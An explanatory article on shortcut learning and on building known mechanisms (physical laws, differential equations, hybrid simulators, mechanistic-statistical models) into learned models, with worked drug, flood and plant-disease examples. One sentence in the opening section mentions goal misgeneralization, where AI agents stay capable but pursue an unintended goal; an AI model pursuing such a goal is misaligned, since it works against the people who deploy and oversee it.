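# Building known mechanisms into learned models to prevent shortcut learning

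## Shortcuts, mechanisms and the ways to combine them

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on cues that merely accompany the right answer in its training data. Such a model scores well on similar data but fails when the cues change. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. One proposed remedy is to build into the model something scientists already know about the system, such as a physical law, the equations of a biological process, or a map of which variables cause which. Researchers have tried this in physics, hydrology, climate science and biology. AI agents can have a related problem called goal misgeneralization, in which they stay capable in new conditions but pursue a goal other than the intended one. Whether a similar remedy could work there is an open question.

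### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a simple network is trained on pictures in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures of the same kind, but drops to random guessing when the shapes appear in other positions, because it has learned to classify by position alone.

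At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The usual way of testing a model can't distinguish them, because developers split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Any cue that predicts the answer in the training part also predicts it in the test part. Distinguishing the rules requires a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions of training and use.

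A shortcut becomes available when the training data contains a spurious correlation, a statistical link between an input and the answer that does not hold in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) traces these links to two origins. Some exist in the world, as when photographs of waterbirds mostly show water in the background. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

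In a well-documented case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861.

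The same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. This was easy to do, since a separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both. Zech and colleagues then drew samples that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the model did about as well on Indiana images as on those from Mount Sinai and NIH. With a tenfold difference, its score on Mount Sinai and NIH images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The engineered samples make the cause of the drop fairly clear, but its size is uncertain because the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

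Larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, so that each class of object tended to have its own JPEG compression setting, a difference largely invisible to the eye. As they strengthened the link between class and compression, accuracy rose on test images compressed the same way and fell on the original test images. A developer with only the matching test set would have concluded that the model was improving. In medicine, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten large models for reading tissue slides. For nine of them, the model's internal representation of a slide predicted the slide's medical centre with 93 to 99% accuracy. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that the accuracy of classifiers built on such models falls steadily as the link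 between centre and diagnosis in the training data strengthens.

Testing a model at another hospital helps detect shortcuts, but can miss those that also work there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that COVID-19 detectors lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance could still have come from shortcuts, because cues such as the patient's sex and position in front of the machine carried over to the new hospitals.

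### Why training finds shortcuts

Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, until its outputs match the labels. The labels give the right answers but not how to reach them, so different rules can fit the data equally well. Inductive bias is whatever leads a model to learn one of these rules rather than another. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of it: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. In standard networks, these together tend to favour simple rules, and shortcuts are often simpler than the intended rule.

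LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, and equals the right answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The shortcut is the easier cue because it carries information about the answer on its own, while neither of the first two numbers does.

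The two-layer network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. Early in training, the weights on the shortcut and the weights on the XOR pattern both grow geometrically, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly a factor of √d, ignoring logarithms. Later the shortcut also slows learning of the XOR pattern. The size of each correction depends on how wrong the network still is, so once the shortcut yields confident right answers on most examples, those examples produce almost no correction and the weights on the XOR pattern barely grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the answer and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with enough training examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

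The proof requires exceptions to be so rare that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d. If exceptions make up a constant share of the data, simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later in training, although it also keeps the shortcut in separate neurons. In a simplified version with a single neuron, the XOR weight eventually grows at the rate 2λ(1−λ)log((1−λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 when one example in ten breaks the shortcut and 0.09 when one in a hundred does. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly found in experiments that a shortcut was easier to learn the more closely it tracked the true label. Counterexamples in the training data therefore matter a good deal, but they have to be available, and in the X-ray case nobody knew beforehand which ones to look for.

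### Where a mechanism can enter a model

A mechanism is the process by which causes in a system produce their effects, and scientists often write it as equations. Mechanisms are attractive for preventing shortcut learning because they are stable across settings. Kidneys clear a drug from the blood by the same process in every hospital, even though hospitals differ in how they assign patients to wards. Building a mechanism into a model deliberately changes the model's inductive bias. Researchers can do this through the inputs, the training objective, the architecture, or a simulator whose parameters are learned. Models of drug concentration include examples of all four.

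A modeller can choose or transform the inputs. In *On inductive biases for the robust and interpretable prediction of drug concentrations*, Janssen, Bennis and colleagues (2024) predict blood levels of factor VIII, a clotting protein given to people with haemophilia A. In some of their models, the network receives the patient's fat-free mass instead of raw weight and height. Fat-free mass is calculated from weight, height and age using a known formula.

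Knowledge can also be added to the training objective as a penalty. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to minimize the usual error plus a term that grows when the output violates a given differential equation. *PBPK-iPINNs* (2025) applies this method to equations for a drug's passage through four compartments of the brain. The penalty is a soft constraint, because the trained network can still violate the equation. Hard constraints are built into the architecture, so they hold whatever the data. For example, Janssen and colleagues pass some of their network's outputs through a function that keeps each one within physiological bounds. In another version, they connect each patient characteristic only to the quantities it is known to affect.

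A hybrid model combines scientific equations with a part learned from data. In one kind, the equations form a simulator that produces the prediction, and the learned part supplies only the numbers that go into it. In *A Deep Neural Network -- Mechanistic Hybrid Model to Predict Pharmacokinetics in Rat* (2023), for example, a neural network estimates a compound's properties from its molecular structure. A standard simulation of a rat's body then uses these properties to calculate drug concentrations, with the body's own parameters held at typical values.

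### When a constraint blocks a shortcut

A constraint blocks a shortcut only if the shortcut violates it, however the constraint is built in. Geirhos and colleagues note that in the stars and moons example, a convolutional network, which applies the same operation at every position in an image, could not have learned the position rule. It could still count white pixels, however, because the count is the same wherever the shape sits. In the X-ray case, one cue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token absorbs X-rays as the physics of radiography requires, so a model with that physics built in could still use it as a cue. Under a soft constraint, a model can learn even a shortcut that violates the constraint if the shortcut improves the fit by more than the penalty.

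### A worked example: the ward and the drug

Suppose a patient receives a dose D of a drug by injection, the drug spreads at once through a volume V, and the body removes a constant fraction k of what remains per hour. The concentration after t hours is then

C(t) = (D/V) exp(−kt).

With D = 100 mg, V = 50 L and k = 0.1 per hour, the concentration starts at 2 mg/L and falls to about 0.74 mg/L after ten hours.

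Suppose also that the hospital supplying the training data sends patients with failing kidneys to intensive care. Their k is 0.05, so they still have 1.21 mg/L after ten hours, while everyone else has 0.74. The ward therefore predicts the concentration, although it has no effect on the drug. At a second hospital, intensive care mostly takes patients with healthy kidneys who are recovering from surgery, and their k is 0.1. The table gives the prediction for an intensive care patient, ten hours after the dose, from four models trained at the first hospital.

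| Model | First hospital (true value 1.21 mg/L) | Second hospital (true value 0.74 mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| No equation, prediction from the ward | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Equation with k fixed at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Equation with k set from kidney function only | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Equation with k set from all inputs, through the ward | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With k fixed, the ward cannot affect the prediction. But the prediction is then wrong for every patient with failing kidneys, and the model looks worse than the shortcut on test data from the first hospital. Setting k from kidney function alone gives the right answer at both hospitals. If a network can set k from every input, however, the ward affects the prediction through k, and the prediction at the second hospital is 65% too high. The predicted curve still satisfies the equation exactly, falling exponentially and never dropping below zero, but its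 values are the same as those of the model with no equation.

A network that receives both kidney function and ward may well use the ward. Steinmann and colleagues note that models tend to use a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one, and a blood test for kidney function has measurement error while a ward label usually has none.

If k is free and each patient has only one blood sample, the equation allows any concentration between 0 and 2 mg/L, because k = (1/t) ln(D/(V·C)) is positive throughout that range. A second sample adds a restriction, because the same k must fit both. A model that infers k from the ward can still meet this restriction, since intensive care patients at the first hospital do have a k of 0.05.

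The equation is still useful because it fixes how concentration depends on time and dose, provided the network does not also use time or dose to set k. *Comparing Scientific Machine Learning With Population Pharmacokinetic and Classical Machine Learning Approaches* found that accurate prediction of drug concentrations generally needed this kind of structure, and that purely data-driven models generally could not extrapolate beyond their training range.

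Working models with the form of the table's last row already exist. Mao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring With a Deep Learning–Based Two-Compartment Predictive Model*, study the antibiotic vancomycin in 5,483 patients of one health system in Houston. In the simpler of their two models, a network sets k and V from 40 continuous variables and a record of 324 medications. The other model computes clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug, from a standard measure of kidney function and multiplies it by a correction that the network sets from all the inputs. A penalty keeps the corrections near typical values but does not limit which inputs can affect them. The results do not suggest that either model relies on a shortcut of this kind, but the test could not have revealed one because Mao and colleagues split their data by patient within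 the one health system.

Janssen and colleagues tested the effect of limiting which inputs each parameter can depend on. They simulated patients and added three irrelevant inputs, one of which sorted people at random into five categories, like a meaningless ward label. With 20 patients to learn from, these inputs raised the typical error of a fully connected network from 13.3 to 18.1 units. A network that contained only the true links between inputs and parameters had an error of 13.3. With 120 patients the gap had nearly closed, at 12.7 against 12.1. More data helped because the irrelevant inputs were pure noise, but more data from the first hospital would only strengthen the shortcut, since the ward does predict the concentration there.

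Thus, in the drug example, the causal knowledge that k depends on the kidneys and not on the ward protects the model, and the equation does not contain this knowledge. Deleting the ward from the inputs may not be enough either, because the model could infer it from a list of medications. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify from a chest X-ray which hospital department had taken it.

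## The case for writing physical laws into the model

Building physical laws into a learned model can help when data are scarce. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, note that measurements of physical, biological and engineering systems are often too expensive to collect in large numbers, and that standard neural networks trained on few examples are unreliable. But scientists often know laws that the measurements must obey, and these laws provide information even where nobody has taken measurements. In an incompressible fluid, for example, as much must flow into any region as flows out, so a learning algorithm can rule out every flow pattern that breaks this law before training on any data.

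*Theory-guided Data Science* (Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues, 2016) makes the argument in statistical terms. When many functions fit a small sample, a slightly different sample can lead a learner to a very different function, a problem statisticians call high variance. The usual remedy is to allow only simple functions, but if the true relation is not among them, the model will be wrong however much data it gets. Discarding only the functions that contradict a known law also reduces variance, and it is unlikely to exclude the true relation, because that relation obeys the law.

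Laws also hold outside the conditions in the training data. In *Deep learning and process understanding for data-driven Earth system science*, Reichstein, Camps-Valls and colleagues (2019) note that geoscience models can do well on training data, and even on test data, yet go badly wrong in new conditions. They recommend using physical equations where theory is strong and learning the rest from data. For instance, a model of water moving through a plant could use the well-established diffusion equations and a network that learns how the plant regulates the flow. They do not claim that physics guarantees good extrapolation, since complex physical models of the Earth system can also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

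*HydroTuring* (2026) found such a failure in a flood model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that reads weather data in sequence and carries a memory from each step to the next. The test added more and more rain, up to ten times the largest storm. The model turned only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain into runoff, although the soil in the test catchment could hold just 320 mm. The inputs were artificial and made the model behave like an average catchment, so the error could differ for a real river. Still, a model required to conserve water would have had to account for the rest of the rain.

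The argument about variance does not cover every shortcut. In the drug example, the link between ward and concentration appears in every sample from the first hospital, so a model that relies on it can have very low variance. Karpatne and colleagues' cautionary example, Google Flu Trends, has a similar difficulty. It estimated US doctors' visits for influenza from the number of related Google searches. After initial success, it overestimated visits by more than a factor of two, largely because its training years were not representative of later ones. Equations for the spread of influenza could have limited how fast the estimates rose, but they do not describe why people search.

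### Early hybrid models

Chemical engineers were combining equations with neural networks by the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow while operators add nutrients. They wrote equations for the part of the process they understood and used a network to estimate the parameters that were hard to derive from theory. The hybrid needed significantly fewer training examples than a network alone and extrapolated much more accurately.

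*Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks* (1994) applies another arrangement to penicillin fermentation. A simple process model makes a rough prediction, a network compensates for its errors, and mass balances act as equality constraints. Where there is no training data, the simple model determines how the combined model extrapolates.

Later in the decade, Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, used networks to solve equations without any measurements. Suppose the equation is dΨ/dx = f(x, Ψ) and the solution must start at Ψ(0) = A. They wrote the solution as

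Ψ(x) = A + x N(x),

where N is the output of a network. The second term vanishes at x = 0, so the starting value is right whatever the network does. Training then adjusts the network until dΨ/dx is close to f at a set of chosen points. In this method the starting value is a hard constraint and the equation is a soft one. Ten points were enough for accurate solutions of several simple test equations.

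Lagaris and colleagues had to work out formulas for the network's derivatives by hand. Software now computes these derivatives for almost any network. In *Reliable and efficient inverse analysis using physics-informed neural networks with distance functions*, Deguchi and Asai (2025) attribute the renewed interest in the approach to better hardware and the spread of machine-learning libraries.

### Penalising violations: the PINN

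A PINN represents an unknown quantity, such as the velocity of a fluid, by a network û(t, x) whose inputs are a time t and a place x. Suppose the true quantity u satisfies

u_t + F[u] = 0,

where u_t is its rate of change over time and F[u] stands for all the other terms in the equation. Putting the network in place of u gives the residual

r(t, x) = û_t + F[û],

which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. The training loss is a weighted sum of three average squared errors:

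L = w₁ · mean |û − measured value|² + w₂ · mean |r|² + w₃ · mean |û − boundary value|².

The first average runs over the measurements. The second runs over collocation points, which are times and places that the modeller samples from the whole region of interest. These points need no measurements, so the modeller can use thousands of them even with very little data. The third average runs over points where the modeller knows the solution in advance, such as its initial state or its value at a wall. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ control how training trades misfit in one term against misfit in another.

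To compute the residual, the software needs the derivatives of the network's output with respect to t and x. It gets them by automatic differentiation. A network is a chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative, and the chain rule combines these into the derivative of the whole. For a network with a single neuron, û(t) = v tanh(wt + b), the result is

dû/dt = v w (1 − tanh²(wt + b)).

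This is exact up to rounding, whereas comparing the outputs at two nearby times would give only an approximation. The software then applies the chain rule again to find how the loss changes with the weights v, w and b, and training adjusts them accordingly.

In the drug example, the residual distinguishes between curves that fit the measurements equally well. The concentration obeys dC/dt + kC = 0, with k = 0.1 per hour for a patient with healthy kidneys. Suppose the only measurements are 2 mg/L at the start and 0.74 mg/L after ten hours. A straight line between them fits both perfectly, but its slope is −0.126 everywhere, so its residual is −0.126 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.074 at the start and −0.126 + 0.1 × 0.74 = −0.052 at the end. The line therefore incurs a penalty, and only the exponential curve makes every term of the loss zero.

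PINNs can solve two kinds of problem. In a forward problem, the modeller knows the equation completely and wants its solution. Raissi and colleagues took Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which smooth waves steepen into near-jumps:

u_t + u u_x − (0.01/π) u_xx = 0.

Raissi and colleagues used 100 initial and boundary values, 10,000 collocation points and a network with 3,021 parameters. The solution had a relative error of 0.07%. With only 20 initial and boundary values, the error was 4.2%. More collocation points did not always reduce the error. With 100 values, it was 6.6% for 2,000 points and 27% for 4,000. They acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

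In an inverse problem, the modeller knows the form of the equation but not all of its parameters. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) treats the two coefficients in Burgers' equation as unknowns and trains them together with the network's weights. From 2,000 clean data points, the method recovered both to within 0.5%. With 10% noise, the errors were 0.1% for one coefficient and 6.4% for the other.

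They also studied a fluid flowing past a cylinder, using 5,000 velocity measurements, or 1% of the simulated data. The network estimated the two unknown coefficients with errors of 0.08% and 4.7%. It also recovered the shape of the pressure field without any pressure data, which is possible because the equations of fluid motion link pressure differences to velocities. The equations do not determine the overall level of pressure.

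The results are impressive for so little data, but Raissi and colleagues generated all of the data from the same equations they put into the loss. The experiments therefore show how much a correct law can add, although real systems rarely match their equations so well.

For a forward problem with a unique solution, the loss rules out shortcuts in principle, because only the true solution brings it to zero. The loss is less restrictive for an inverse problem. In the drug example, a network can set k from the ward and still bring the residual to zero. Even for a forward problem, the loss prevents shortcuts only if training succeeds, and in practice the trained network can violate its equation.

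### Correcting the output: constraint layers

A constraint layer guarantees that a model's output obeys a law by correcting the output before it leaves the model. Suppose a network produces a list of numbers ŷ, and the law requires Cy = b, where C is a matrix and b a known vector. The smallest correction is the solution of

minimise ½‖y − ŷ‖² subject to Cy = b.

To solve this, introduce a vector μ with one entry for each equation in the law, and look for a stationary point of

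½‖y − ŷ‖² + μᵀ(Cy − b).

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives y = ŷ − Cᵀμ. Putting this into Cy = b gives Cŷ − CCᵀμ = b, so μ = (CCᵀ)⁻¹(Cŷ − b), provided that none of the equations repeats what the others already imply. The corrected output is therefore

y = ŷ − Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹(Cŷ − b).

The term Cŷ − b is the amount by which the network's prediction violates the law, and the matrices in front of it spread the correction over the outputs.

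Suppose 6 litres per second flow into a tank that keeps a constant level, and a network predicts outflows of 3 and 4 through two pipes. The law is y₁ + y₂ = 6, so C = (1 1) and b = 6. The predictions add up to 7, which is 1 too many. The layer divides this excess by CCᵀ = 2, subtracts the resulting 0.5 litres per second from each prediction, and returns 2.5 and 3.5.

If the true outflows are 3 and 3, the correction has made the first prediction worse, but it has reduced the total squared error from 1 to 0.5. When the law is true, this kind of correction can never increase the total squared error, because it moves the prediction straight towards the set of outputs that obey the law, which includes the true values.

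Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, tested such a layer on simulated chemical processes. In a reactor that turns benzene and ethylene into ethylbenzene, each unit of benzene consumed must become a unit of product. On rescaled data, a plain network violated the balances by about 0.1, one with a penalty by about 0.0001, and one with the layer by about 0.0000001, roughly the software's rounding error.

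The layer also made predictions more accurate. For a simulated chemical plant, its typical test error was 26% lower than the plain network's. Applying the same correction only after training reduced the error by just 2%. The penalty made the error four times higher, which may reflect a poor choice of penalty weight. In a distillation process, the layer's advantage nearly disappeared with the largest training set, as expected if laws matter most when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues drew their training and test data from the same simulators, so these results are weak evidence of how the layer would perform under new conditions.

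The tank example helps explain why it matters whether the layer is present during training. After the correction, the first outflow is 3 + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)/2, and the second is the rest of the 6. Raising both raw predictions by the same amount changes neither outflow, so a network trained with the layer needs to learn only the difference between its two outputs.

A shortcut can also enter through that difference. Suppose the training records come from two operators, one of whom prefers the first pipe. The network can then learn to split the flow according to the operator's name. Its outputs will still satisfy the balance, but they will be wrong when the operators change their habits. In general, a law with m independent equations removes m of the ways in which the outputs can vary and leaves the others open, so in the tank even outflows of −1 and 7 satisfy the balance.

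Ruling out negative flows requires an inequality constraint, and many physical laws are nonlinear. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) handles both inequalities and nonlinear laws by using Newton's method, a standard way to solve nonlinear equations, to find the permitted output nearest to the network's original one. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) instead uses a piecewise-linear correction for nonlinear equalities.

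Sometimes a modeller can build the law into the form of the output instead of correcting the output. For the flow past a cylinder, Raissi and colleagues had the network produce a function ψ, from which they computed the two velocity components as u = ψ_y and v = −ψ_x. Conservation of mass requires u_x + v_y = 0, and this holds automatically because ψ_yx − ψ_xy = 0. Other researchers have designed networks that conserve water or energy.

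### Learning inside a simulator

The third method keeps the scientific equations as a working simulator and puts the network inside it. In *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020) call a differential equation universal if all or part of it is supplied by a network or another function flexible enough to approximate any relation. They argue that much of deep learning's success came from building structure into networks, such as convolutions for images, and that scientific equations can play the same role where data is scarce.

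One of their examples is the Lotka–Volterra model of prey x and predators y:

dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = γxy − δy.

Suppose a scientist knows the birth rate α of the prey and assumes that predators die at a constant rate, but doesn't know how the two species affect each other. The scientist can write

dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y)
dy/dt = −θy + U₂(x, y),

and train a network to supply U₁ and U₂ along with the unknown death rate θ. Afterwards, Rackauckas and colleagues searched for simple formulas that matched the trained network, and recovered the correct interaction terms from limited data. The same kind of search failed when they applied it to the data without the partly known equations. The recovered equations also predicted the populations beyond the period covered by the data.

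Training requires the derivative of the simulator's output with respect to whatever the network supplies. The drug example shows how this works. With steps of one hour, a simple solver multiplies the concentration by 1 − k at each step, so the prediction after ten hours is

C₁₀ = 2(1 − k)¹⁰.

With k = 0.1, the predicted concentration is 0.70 mg/L, slightly below the exact value of 0.74 because the steps are coarse. Its derivative with respect to k is −20(1 − k)⁹, or about −7.7, so raising k by 0.01 lowers the prediction by about 0.08. If the measured concentration is 1.21, the prediction is too low and training reduces k. When a network sets k from a blood test, training uses the chain rule to adjust the network's weights.

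For larger systems, software usually computes these derivatives with adjoint methods, some of which solve a second differential equation backwards in time. These methods remain practical with many variables and parameters, although some versions are unstable when a system combines very fast and very slow processes. Unlike a PINN, this kind of model satisfies its equations from the start of training, apart from the solver's numerical error, because the solver uses those equations to compute every prediction.

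Streamflow is a good test for this method, because hydrologists have long records and an established purely learned rival, the LSTM. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs...*, started from HBV, a model that treats a river basin as a set of connected stores for snow, soil water and groundwater. One of its equations gives the share of rain and snowmelt that passes through the soil towards the river:

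share = (S/S_max)^β, up to a maximum of 1,

where S is the water in the soil and S_max is what the soil can hold. If the soil is half full and β = 2, then 10 mm of a 40 mm rainfall passes through and 30 mm stays in the soil. Once the soil is full, all further rain passes through.

Nobody can measure β for a whole basin, so Feng and colleagues used a network to set it and HBV's other parameters from the weather and 35 attributes of each basin, such as slope, soil and land cover. The simulator then computed the streamflow, and gradients of the error passed back through its equations into the network. The team trained one network on records for 671 American basins from 1980 to 1995 and tested it on the same basins from 1995 to 2010.

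Hydrologists score such models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average flow. The table gives the median scores Feng and colleagues report.

| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Original HBV equations, parameters set by a network | 0.628 |
| Modified HBV, constant parameters | 0.694 |
| Modified HBV, two parameters that change daily | 0.715 |
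| LSTM | 0.72 |

The hybrid nearly matched the LSTM while tracking the water budget. It also predicted quantities absent from its training data, such as evaporation from soil and plants. Its evaporation estimates had a median correlation of 0.85 with estimates based on satellite data. These extra outputs can help detect shortcuts, because a model that predicts the right flow for the wrong reason may still predict implausible values for evaporation or groundwater. The LSTM outputs only streamflow, so it can't be checked this way.

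The equations rule out some shortcuts. The model cannot create water or lose it unaccounted for, and it cannot keep absorbing rain into soil that is already full, as the LSTM in *HydroTuring* in effect did. But the network that sets the parameters can still use any pattern in the 35 attributes. It could identify a region from its climate and soil and assign parameters that happened to work there in the training years. A test on the same basins would not reveal this. Feng and colleagues expected their model to lose less accuracy than an LSTM in basins without stream gauges, but left testing this for later work.

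Parameters that change daily weaken the protection further. If the soil is half full, a β of 0.15 sends 90% of the rain onwards and a β of 6.6 sends only 1%. A network that could set β to any positive value each day could produce almost any share, just as a freely chosen k can produce almost any drug concentration. Feng and colleagues warn that with too many such parameters the system may turn back into a kind of LSTM. They let at most two vary, and most of the improvement over the original HBV came before they let any vary.

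The inputs of the learned part also limit which shortcuts it can use. In the predator and prey example, U₁ and U₂ receive only the two populations, so they cannot use the name of the research station or the date. But they can still make up for an error elsewhere in the equations. If θ is too high, for instance, U₂ can add back the missing predators, and the combined model will fit the data equally well.

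### A recent success in flood prediction

A national flood model built on the same approach has since outperformed the National Water Model, which the US government uses in its operations. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation...* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) extended the learned HBV model from daily to hourly steps and added equations for water travelling down the river network and for rain that falls too fast to soak into the ground. The new model covers more than 800,000 stretches of river. At 2,831 gauges between 2009 and 2018, its median hourly score was 0.683, against 0.461 for the National Water Model. It also captured 33% more of the floods of a size that occurs, on average, once in 50 years or less often. A flood counted as captured if the model predicted its peak to within 20% of the true size and three hours of the true time.

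The National Water Model also contains physical equations, so this comparison mainly shows the benefit of learning their parameters from a large dataset. A comparison with LSTMs is a better test of the equations themselves. On a standard set of smaller basins, the hybrid's overall score was 0.710, compared with 0.726 and 0.716 for two hourly LSTMs, but the hybrid did better on the rarest events. For floods expected once a century or less often, one of the LSTMs had a median error of 59.4% in the size of the peak and 5.5 hours in its timing. The hybrid's error was about 39% in size, which is 34% lower, and 3 hours in timing.

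Supporters of physical laws would predict this pattern, since the largest floods have the fewest precedents in the training data. However, the LSTMs used different weather data, which may account for part of the gap. A comparison within Yang and colleagues' model avoids that problem. When they removed the equations for rain that falls too fast to soak in and narrowed the range allowed for fast runoff, the overall score fell only from 0.710 to 0.706. But errors in peak size rose for floods of every rarity, and the reduced model badly underestimated extreme floods in some small basins. The removed parts had also given the model more freedom to fit sharp peaks, so the physics in the equations may not explain all of the difference. Even the full model does worse in dry regions, with a median score of 0.343 in the most arid basins, compared with 0.729 in humid ones.

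## The case for mechanistic-statistical models in biology

Biologists rarely have a law as dependable as the conservation of water, and they often can't observe the process they want to model. For instance, inspectors find a plant disease on an island only after it has arrived, and only in the places where they happen to look. A mechanistic-statistical model deals with this by combining three layers. A process equation describes changes in a hidden state, such as the share of plants with the disease at each place and time. An observation model specifies the probability of each recorded measurement given the hidden state. Statistical inference then finds parameter values that make the recorded data probable.

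The approach developed in ecology, where data are patchy. In *Mechanical-statistical modeling in ecology*, Soubeyrand, Neuvonen and Penttinen (2009) note that surveys of most natural populations cannot cover large areas and long periods in fine detail. They cite hierarchical models that Wikle and Berliner published a few years earlier, which also separate an ecological process from the data about it. In 2011, Roques and colleagues applied the approach to the spread of the pine processionary moth.

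### Dating an invasion

Abboud, Bonnefon and colleagues (2018), in *Dating and localizing an invasion from post-introduction data*, used such a model to estimate when and where the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* entered Corsica. The bacterium has killed many olive trees in Italy, and inspectors first detected it in southern Corsica in 2015. The hidden state is u(t, x), the probability that a host plant at place x carries the infection at time t. Where winters are mild enough, it follows

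u_t = DΔu + bu(1 − u/K).

The term DΔu describes the infection spreading from places with more of it to places with less, b is the growth rate, and K is the level at which growth stops. In colder areas, −αu replaces the growth term, so the infection dies out at rate α unless more of it arrives from elsewhere. The parameters D, b, K and α are unknown, as are the date and place of the first infection.

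In the observation model, a plant sampled at time t and place x tests positive with probability u(t, x). Suppose one set of parameters gives two sampled plants infection probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and only the second plant tests positive. The probability of these results is (1 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48. Under another set of parameters, which gives both plants a probability of 0.5, it is 0.25. The likelihood of a set of parameters is this product taken over all sampled plants. Bayesian inference multiplies the likelihood by a prior probability, which expresses what the researchers believed about the parameters before seeing the data. No formula gives u directly, so a computer solves the equation for many trial sets of parameters, weights each set by its likelihood and prior, and draws later trials from the region where the weights are highest.

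Through the process equation, samples taken after 2015 provide information about earlier years. However, the estimated arrival date depends on the estimated speed of spread. An infection that has reached 30 km from its origin could have spread at 3 km a year for ten years or 6 km a year for five, so Abboud and colleagues estimate the date and speed together. Samples from several years help because they show the speed more directly. The model also assumes that later introductions had a negligible effect. If the bacterium arrived twice, the model might estimate too early an arrival or too fast a spread.

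### Separating biology from sampling

Supporters of these models argue that describing how people collected the data keeps sampling habits from being mistaken for biology. Suppose inspectors test 100 plants in a district one year and find 10 infections, then test 400 the next year and find 40. A model trained on the number of reported infections would learn that the disease had quadrupled. The observation model above would estimate an infection rate of 10% in both years. Similarly, a model trained on a map of reports could score well by learning where inspectors go, perhaps from the distance to the nearest road. This shortcut would fail once the inspectors changed their routes.

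The correction works only if the observation model is right. Abboud and colleagues assume that, at a given time and place, inspectors are as likely to sample a healthy plant as a sick one. If inspectors choose plants with brown leaves, the share of positive tests will exceed the true infection rate. *Mechanistic-statistical model for the expansion of ash dieback* (2024) handles a related problem by adding a layer between infection and observation. One submodel describes how a fungus spreads through leaves and leaf litter, another how infection leads to visible symptoms, and a third how the observations depend on the symptoms and the plots that surveyors visited.

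The observation model is useful even without a process equation. A neural network trained on individual test results, rather than counts of positive tests, would also avoid the mistake in the example. The process equation adds information about times and places with no samples.

### What the data cannot determine

A model can fit well and still have the wrong parameters. Identifiability is whether the data could, in principle, determine the parameters uniquely. For example, suppose the test for *Xylella* detects only a fraction s of infections. The probability of a positive test is then v = su, and substituting u = v/s into the equation gives

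v_t = DΔv + bv(1 − v/(sK)).

We can therefore estimate the product of the test's sensitivity s and the infection plateau K from the data, but not s and K separately. A test that finds every infection when the plateau is 40% gives the same results as one that finds half of them when the plateau is 80% and the initial infection level is also twice as high. More field samples would not separate s from K, but testing plants known to be infected would.

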